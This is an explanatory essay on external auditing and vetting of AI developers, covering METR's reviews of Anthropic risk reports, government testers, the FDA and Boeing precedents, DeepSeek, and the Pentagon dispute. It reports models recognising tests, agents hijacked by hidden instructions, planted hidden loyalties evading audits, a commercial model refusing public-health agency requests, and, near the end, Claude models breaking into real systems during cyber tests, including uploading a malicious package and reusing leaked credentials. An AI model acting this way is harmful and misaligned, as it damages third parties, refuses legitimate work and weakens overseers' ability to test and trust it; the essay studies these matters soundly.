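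The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

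A reader of the public report could therefore have agreed with METR's rating but trusted the monitoring too much. This matters because models are becoming more capable, and once a model can do serious harm, monitoring will be one of the few things left to prevent it.

METR's reviewers could see what Anthropic had removed from the public report, but they could not check the internal report against the logs it was based on, so they would have missed any failure that Anthropic's staff had overlooked.

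METR had access to more material in earlier reviews. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the risk report, and answered more than two dozen questions.

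METR (2026) agreed in March with Anthropic's assessment that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened that assessment. METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody can have before a model's release.

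In November, METR published a review of another section of the August report, on AI automating research, after seeing a private version and extensive internal data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

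The private version also showed that a public statement was only narrowly defensible, which readers without the private figures could not have known. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

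### Government testers

Governments can contribute knowledge that developers lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, such as some weapons research. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed.

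What a government tester learns depends on which version of a model it receives. When the British institute tested Mythos 5, it ran the model without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. This is the right way to estimate what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards.

Giving a tester an unprotected model is also more dangerous. In one exercise, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. One of the faults this exposed was in the test setup, and the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. A developer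 that hands over an unprotected model should ask how the tester will contain it.

Time can limit a test as much as access does. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got access to the model's successor about three weeks before it went on sale, which was long enough to report a problem and receive an updated variant from OpenAI. If a government institute receives the finished model two days before launch and finds a fault, the developer may have to either postpone the launch or release the model with the fault.

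### Secrets, theft and delay

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions safety evidence that could help malicious people and commercially sensitive details of training and computing power. Thieves also target testers' files. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

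Developers are vulnerable to theft too, and Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier AI companies that have already had research secrets stolen. It makes sense to weigh the extra risk of letting testers in against the chance that they will find a weakness before a thief does.

The simplest way to reduce the extra risk is to keep the material on the developer's premises. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work on company equipment. Brundage and colleagues suggest further restrictions borrowed from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditing firm could similarly assign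 different people to each AI company. This would reduce the chance of one developer's methods reaching another, but it would require more experts, who are scarce.

A tester may need to run a model without being able to copy it, and the developer should not see the test questions. In principle, a protected computing environment can keep each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic, the British institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried this using secure areas on Nvidia chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials involved only small systems not in commercial use, so the method is promising but unproven for frontier models.

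Auditors can publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that, under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information, and it used a similar power heavily in the study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

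METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

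METR's main published estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's access gave it a better basis for this judgement, but the public could not work through most of the evidence and had to take much of the judgement on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this kind of arrangement. She thinks outside verification and auditing are valuable aims, but that people are discussing them too early because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies rarely make claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot find mistakes in the methods or agree on better ones.

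Her objection is strongest for dangers that researchers have only begun to measure. It is weaker for a claim such as "the company followed its release procedure", which an auditor can check without publishing the minutes of every meeting. At present, a tester can say that evidence is missing, but readers cannot judge whether the company needed to remove it. For disputed questions about control, a company should have to justify each redaction to a regulator that has seen the full report.

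An AAL-1 audit that starts when a model is finished could delay its release by weeks while rivals carry on. Auditors can save time by starting on an earlier version, though the developer may change the model before release. Testers who already work inside the company have an advantage because they know its systems before the final version arrives.

Developers and auditors also disagree about what the access is for. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning, try different methods to see whether the conclusions hold, or supply skills and staff the developer lacks. It says this work complements but does not replace internal safety processes. In its account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

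That is a reasonable way to hire specialist help but a poor way to confirm a company's claims, because the company can choose which claims are tested and when. The Forum acknowledges that to repeat a test exactly, an assessor needs nearly the same model and the original prompts and scoring rules, some of which may be secret. It adds that a review of documents can find bad reasoning but may describe safeguards as the company designed them instead of as they work.

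Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen an investigation when they find something worrying. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. A developer could still keep its training methods secret, but it would not get a clean report on claims the auditor could check only by seeing those methods.

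### When a finding expires

A fracture detector stays the same until its supplier issues a new version, but a chatbot can become more dangerous without any change to its underlying model. The developer might relax a filter, connect the model to a new tool, give it a memory of past conversations, or send some users' questions to a different model. An audit done in March may therefore describe a product that is no longer available in June.

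Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would check more often the things that change more quickly. Auditors would examine a company's safety culture and decision-making once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated tests would run continuously to detect changes in how the product behaves.

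An expiry rule could be too strict. If any change voided a certificate, a developer would lose its certificate by repairing a dangerous fault but keep it by leaving the fault alone. A hospital could check each update to its fracture detector by running the old and new versions on a private set of past scans and comparing the results. If the new version does no worse, the old finding can stand until the next full test. If it misses fractures that the old version caught, the hospital goes back to the laboratory. The same approach could work for changes to a frontier product's filters and tools, but a much more capable model needs new tests, since the old ones may be too easy to reveal what it can do.

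Some claims about frontier models are already limited to certain models. The argument in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion even for those. Neither the argument nor the review applied to the more capable Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

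The October finding on misalignment should have a similar limit. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the July models had limited capabilities. Their conclusion should expire when Anthropic starts using a substantially more capable model internally, which may be well before the public hears of it.

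## What it means to vet a developer

Outsiders cannot test a model they do not know exists. They have to rely on the company to test it, guard it and stop using it if it proves dangerous, so they need a way to judge the company. Some people who call for "trusted developers" mean companies that test carefully, keep their systems secure and deal honestly with faults. Others mean companies whose ownership, location or loyalties are acceptable to the buyer, which is often a government.

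The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky did well by the first standard but failed the second. Its products regularly scored near the top in independent laboratories' tests, and in 2020 TÜV Austria certified its information security under ISO 27001. The United States still banned sales of its software in 2024 because the Russian government could force the company to help it spy. Boeing had the opposite problem. The American aircraft maker's loyalty was not in doubt, but its working practices contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

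When a brochure calls a supplier a "trusted developer", it might mean only that the company keeps its servers in a particular place, such as Ohio. A hospital should ask who examined the supplier and what they checked for.

### What an examiner looks for

An examiner of working practices usually wants to know about five things. For each, a record of something that actually happened is better evidence than a document about it, because a company can easily produce such a document.

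| Subject | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A written test procedure | A release that the company delayed or changed because of a test |
| Handling of incidents | A form for reporting faults | Several old complaints, followed from the first report to the repair |
| Security | A security policy | The results of an outside team's attempt to break in, and proof of the repairs |
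| Authority to stop a release | An organisation chart | An occasion when the person in charge used that authority |
| Staff who can object | A confidential hotline | An anonymous staff survey, and interviews with people who objected |

Objections and the power to stop a release matter most when a launch is late, which is also when managers are most tempted to ignore them. An examiner who visits in a quiet month should ask for the records of the last rushed launch.

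An examiner should also compare a company's current promises with its old ones. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside rule prevented it. ARI advocates for federal rules, so it has a reason to stress such cases. A company can have good reasons for changing a safety policy, and the examiner can ask why the policy changed and who approved it.

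### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for examining how an organisation manages AI. It requires an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their likely effects on people, decide what to do about them, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it can justify doing so. A certifier reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check every year.

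Like ISO 9001, the standard sets no pass mark for any product. Two suppliers of fracture detectors could both hold the certificate even if one product missed 5% of fractures and the other 40%, as long as each company had assessed its risks and followed suitable procedures. The company also chooses which parts of its business to put forward for certification, so a hospital should check that the certificate covers the team that makes the detector.

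Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests. Schellman had certified a system for managing risk, not the safety of every test environment, so the break-ins don't mean that it made a mistake. But a customer could not have used the certificate to judge how likely such a break-in was.

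### Grading a project with a maturity matrix

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, presents a method designed to let outsiders examine both how a team works and what it produces. An assessor interviews the project's leaders, designers and developers, the people who install and use the system, and those it affects, and collects data, code, models and documents. By contrast, the paper classes ISO/IEC 42001 among the tools that organisations mainly use to govern themselves.

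The assessor then fills in a "maturity matrix", a marking scheme that covers the project from the decision to use AI through to monitoring the finished system. The assessor grades each topic once for process and once for outcome, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

One topic is whether the system fits into the organisation's existing work. Suppose the makers of the fracture detector studied how radiologists decide which scan to read next, and got the department's approval for the change. They would earn a high grade for process. But if the software is so slow that radiologists have usually opened the scan before the flag appears, the old arrangement was better and the outcome deserves a low grade. An assessor who graded only the process would miss that the product is useless.

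The assessor uses all these grades to reach one of four overall results: the project falls short of baseline expectations, it meets them, it follows best practice throughout, or the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Making the last of these a formal result is a good idea, because a company that withholds its records then can't present an incomplete assessment as a favourable one.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two projects. At a large private firm, they interviewed four people about an abandoned tool for tagging business documents. One said that leaders had pushed for the project to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. At a public agency, Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. A staff member who would use the tool wanted to know how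 it affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some knowledge of early decisions was lost when their members left.

An accuracy test would not have found any of this. But the researchers did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so they tried only the interviewing half of their method. They also did the assessments themselves, and the trials cannot show whether two independent assessors would agree. Three of the six outside experts they consulted thought differences in assessors' skills or judgement, among other things, could cause mistakes. One said the method was less applicable to general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to a third-party assessment. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

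A larger gap in the evidence is the link between good processes and better systems, which Kim and colleagues treat as a widely accepted premise. They acknowledge that proving it would take long studies in many fields. The premise is plausible, since a team that investigates complaints will probably fix more faults than one that ignores them. But nobody knows how much better a hospital's fracture detector is likely to be if its maker is rated "industry-leading" rather than "basic".

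### Why regulate the company

The case for examining frontier AI companies depends only partly on whether good companies make better products. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large developers as companies instead of to particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

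Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how drugs and banks are regulated. Once a drug has left the factory, it seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does, so a regulator can approve drugs one by one. A bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight through bad management, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on how the company protects and monitors it every day.

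Rules aimed at models also need a way to decide which models to cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI's small o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It was one of a new group that perform better when they use more computing power to answer, and a training threshold does not include that computing power.

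A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but then developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities. It would also have to define a "new" model, although developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in any system.

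Their examples help explain what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole from a part. An auditor who examines a single model in isolation can go wrong in four ways:

- She can miss a danger that comes from a combination. A capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons may be fairly safe, and so may a weak model that knows a lot, but someone could use the two together.
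- She can miss what the company does with the model in-house, such as trading on financial markets.
- She can miss weaknesses in the company's security or management. A thief who steals a secret training method can build a dangerous model elsewhere, and the model she tested will be no different.
- She can miss the spread of a fault. If the company uses an unreliable model to build or monitor other systems, those may become unreliable too.

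Ball and Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent support for auditing companies. Their argument is still persuasive for the few companies it covers.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Dangerous abilities might also spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They say rules for the largest companies would then still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

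They don't apply their argument to narrow products, such as fracture detectors. It would be weaker there, because most of the harm would come from the product itself rather than from its developer.

### The FDA's precertification pilot

Medical software is nevertheless where an American regulator tried most seriously to assess the company before the product. The FDA launched its Software Precertification pilot, known as Pre-Cert, in 2017. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, the agency hoped to approve software partly based on how much it trusted the manufacturer. Software makers issue updates often, while the legal framework for medical devices dates from 1976.

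FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* summarises the design's four parts. The FDA would first carry out an "excellence appraisal" of the company. It would then decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale, shorten any review it required, and monitor the product's performance in use.

Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more parties.

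In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith complained that the FDA was exceeding its powers with the pilot. According to Citeline's opinion article *Digital Health Precertification*, the agency responded by tying the pilot to an existing route called De Novo, which weakened the pilot. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and few of the companies' products qualified. Any approval would also have set rules for later devices of the same kind, including those from companies the FDA had never appraised.

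FDA staff first re-reviewed old applications, using a summary of the company appraisal in place of some of the usual paperwork. They concluded that the summary should be either a brief statement that the company had passed or a detailed report, because anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially among reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The staff then compared mock applications with real ones for new products. Every real product still went through the normal review.

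During the appraisals, the FDA collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, covering complaints, defects, security and the withdrawal of faulty updates, among others. It found that tracking such measures over time was more informative than reading a company's procedures. But the first appraisals had no fixed criteria, because the FDA didn't want to restrict the design too early, and their results were too vague to support a regulatory decision.

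FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law. It also found that a company appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that such reviews were particularly valuable for riskier or novel ones. More work was needed before FDA could identify even low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough. FDA did think appraisals could shorten reviews, since companies would not have to resubmit information about their working methods with every product.

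The pilot was a poor test of whether good companies make good software. The FDA had nine volunteers and few eligible products, and it did not check whether the companies with the best appraisals had the safest products. Like Kim and colleagues, the FDA assumed that good processes lead to good results.

Pear Therapeutics, one of the participants, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the final report. An examiner who checks software quality but ignores the supplier's finances could leave a hospital with software that nobody maintains.

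The FDA's web page *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* lists the pilot as completed. Congress has since given the FDA a narrower power. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan with its product that describes later changes and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA published guidance on these plans for AI products in December 2024. Such plans allow for frequent updates, but the permission covers only one product and depends on specified tests, regardless of the company's reputation.

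The FDA still inspects manufacturers' quality systems. Since February 2026, its rules for those systems have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for managing the quality of medical devices.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation law goes further than Pre-Cert would have, because it lets the regulator authorise a manufacturer to approve much of its own work. Selected Boeing employees check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) while remaining on the company's payroll, so the FAA doesn't have to hire thousands of engineers with the same knowledge of Boeing's aircraft.

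By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. These plans set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of an aircraft meets the rules. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether this made the aircraft vulnerable if the sensor failed. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

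Investigators for the US House of Representatives later obtained the results of a November 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees who responded, all of whom did work for the FAA, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. An examiner who asked for that survey would have had a warning nearly two years before the first crash.

Boeing had decades of experience and a written procedure for its delegated work, so an examiner reviewing its record and documents could have rated it highly. The case suggests that a company's employees should not have final approval over a novel feature whose failure could kill everyone on board. The same applies to an AI company whose safety team reports to the manager responsible for the launch. The case does not prove that delegation always fails, because American regulators had relied on it for decades while flying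 became much safer.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and forbade managers to interfere with them. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing do these inspections again in alternate weeks. Returning inspections gradually is a sensible way to restore trust, because the FAA can take them back if Boeing's standards slip.

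### Judging developers by origin

Many governments check a developer's nationality first. When the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, several restricted its chatbot within weeks. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads over privacy and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek made changes. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds.

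DeepSeek could change the conduct that the Italian and South Korean regulators objected to, but it can do much less about its exposure to the Chinese government, whose intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state. This exposure is a reasonable concern for a service that stores users' conversations in China, and testing the chatbot's answers would not resolve it. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and a hospital that ran one on its own isolated computers would not send patients' records to China.

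The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing institute, examined downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models tested. When the testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

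These results are good evidence about the security of the models tested, but they reveal little about Chinese developers in general, because another Chinese company might do better and an American one worse. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which was promoting American AI at the time, so having a laboratory in a third country repeat the tests would be useful.

A test can occasionally find a fault that seems related to a model's origin. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that one DeepSeek model wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Testers found this increase only because they thought to mention Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

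The best argument for sometimes excluding developers by origin is that testers cannot try every phrase that might trigger hidden behaviour, and a hostile government would choose one they were unlikely to guess. An army has good reason to avoid that risk in a weapons system, even if it has no evidence against the model in question. The argument is much weaker for a translation tool in a public library, where sabotage would achieve little.

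### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about an American company's conduct. The facts below come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's security agency cleared it to support top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

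In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law to treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

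Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Notice & Comment, a law blog, pointed out that he used a rarely used statute when the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

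Two courts then reached different results. In California, the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was a loss of "trust", which it blamed on the company's hostility in the press. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

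On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The decision did not overturn the California ruling because it concerned a separate designation under a different statute.

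On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision would expose companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

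The Pentagon's defenders make a serious argument that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the appeals judges in the majority made a related point in May, saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work."

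Something similar had happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. It is important to know whether the military version would refuse legitimate orders, but testers could find out by giving it realistic orders and counting the refusals. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the company could not enforce them through the software.

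The appeals court itself had written in April that Anthropic's refusal was the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A refusal to accept contract terms is a good reason to look for another supplier, but it is weak evidence that a company would sabotage its product. The disputes over DeepSeek and Anthropic involve several complaints that need different evidence:

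| Complaint about a developer | What would help settle it | Is it about security? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government can demand users' data | The location of the servers and the law that applies there | Yes |
| The model follows instructions from attackers | Tests with realistic attacks | Yes |
| The developer can alter or disable the product after delivery | An inspection of the installed system and its update process | Yes |
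| The model may refuse legitimate requests | Tests on the buyer's own tasks | Partly: a refusal could endanger a mission |
| The contract forbids some lawful uses | The text of the contract | Only if the buyer has no substitute |
| The company criticises the government | Nothing, since criticism shows only an opinion | No |

### How vetting can go wrong

Vetting a company can turn into checking its paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing will become a "checkbox exercise", and Kim and colleagues fear that companies will use assessments merely to look compliant. Performance measures like the FDA's are harder to fake than written procedures, but they can still mislead. If complaints count against a company, it can improve its score by hiding the complaints form. An examiner can call a few customers at random and check whether their problems appear in the company's records. She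 should also expect a company that looks hard for faults to record more of them, at least at first.

Vetting, like testing, has fixed costs that burden small firms most, so it too can protect established companies from competition. Large companies can also afford staff just to prepare for examiners. The $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest avoids this problem for frontier AI by exempting small developers. In medicine, such an exemption would put patients at risk, but an examiner could charge by company size and ask a firm of twelve people for evidence of good habits rather than a compliance department.

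Established companies may gain even more if they help write the rules. The Trump administration is considering a government-supervised industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Lawfare reports that critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it, but argues that carefully designed governance and supervision can reduce both dangers. It would help to give hospitals, other customers and independent researchers enough votes to block a rule that mainly keeps newcomers out.

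Political misuse is harder to prevent, because the government that vets a developer may also be its customer or the target of its criticism. ARI (2026) says that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A company whose model is blocked this way cannot know whether it should improve its security or avoid upsetting officials, and other companies may decide not to criticize the government.

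A government that excludes a developer should therefore say which complaint it is making, show its evidence and let the developer reply before the exclusion takes effect, except in an emergency. If the evidence is secret, a judge can examine it in private. An agency that only dislikes a developer's terms can buy from someone else without calling the developer a security risk.

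## Whether testing and vetting can replace each other

Testing a product and vetting its maker both cost money, so a buyer that has paid for one may hope to skip the other. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads referral letters and copies patients' drug doses into their records, and it will accept fewer than one wrong dose in 1,000. It could be in any of four positions:

| Product tested? | Maker vetted? | What the hospital still doesn't know | What it could reasonably do |
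|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Whether there are faults that neither examiner looked for | Use the software and keep counting errors |
| Yes | No | How someone made the software, and whether updates will be as good | Use only the tested version, with a pharmacist checking each dose |
| No | Yes | How often the software misreads this hospital's letters | Run it silently, so that nobody acts on the output |
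| No | No | Nearly everything | Keep it away from patients' records |

Neither testing nor vetting is necessary for every use. Hospital staff can ask an untested chatbot from an obscure company to write a quiz for the Christmas party, because a bad question does no harm. The hospital does need test results for software that handles drug doses, because even a company with excellent habits can sell software that can't read this hospital's letters. It may also need to vet the developer, depending on what the test could have missed.

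### A model from an unknown maker

Suppose the hospital downloads a free model, cannot find out who made it, and sees it pass every test. Someone may still have trained the model to behave differently under a condition so rare that no tester encounters it. If the condition occurs in one letter in a million, a test on 3,000 random letters has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The test result would be correct, because the model rarely fails on random letters. But anyone who knows the condition can create it on purpose, so the average failure rate doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

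Someone other than the developer could add hidden behaviour to a model, since anyone can modify a model that is free to download (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Earlier research found that such behaviour can survive later safety training. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty in test models and found that audits conducted only from the outside mostly missed it, but checking the training data exposed it.

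Knowing how a model was made can add to testing mainly by helping examiners find hidden behaviour. An examiner with the training data can look for the cause of such behaviour instead of guessing what triggers it. It also helps to know which earlier model the developer started from and who could have altered the files since. But a dishonest developer could hand over a cleaned-up dataset, so the examiner needs some evidence that the developer really trained the model on that data.

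The hospital can have an expert inspect the internals of a downloadable model, which it usually can't do with a famous company's chatbot because that model stays on the company's computers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* describes one way to do this. The researchers train a second model to match the suspect model's internal activity on harmless text, then look for prompts on which the two differ. The method detected several kinds of hidden behaviour in their experiments, but a clean result would not prove that a model was safe.

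For the dose software, the hospital could reasonably use the anonymous model on an isolated computer if it keeps the exact files the laboratory tested and a pharmacist compares every dose with the letter. It should not let the model change prescriptions unattended.

### Anthropic's four incidents

By the summer of 2026, an audit firm had certified Anthropic's management system, METR had reviewed several of its risk reports, and the Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work. Yet Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests.

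In each exercise, Anthropic asked a Claude model to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

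- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model checked at length whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.
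- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic has studied this case in less depth.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the three incidents the company then knew about as closer to operational failures, a diagnosis it withdrew in September. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic had accepted that they believed this.

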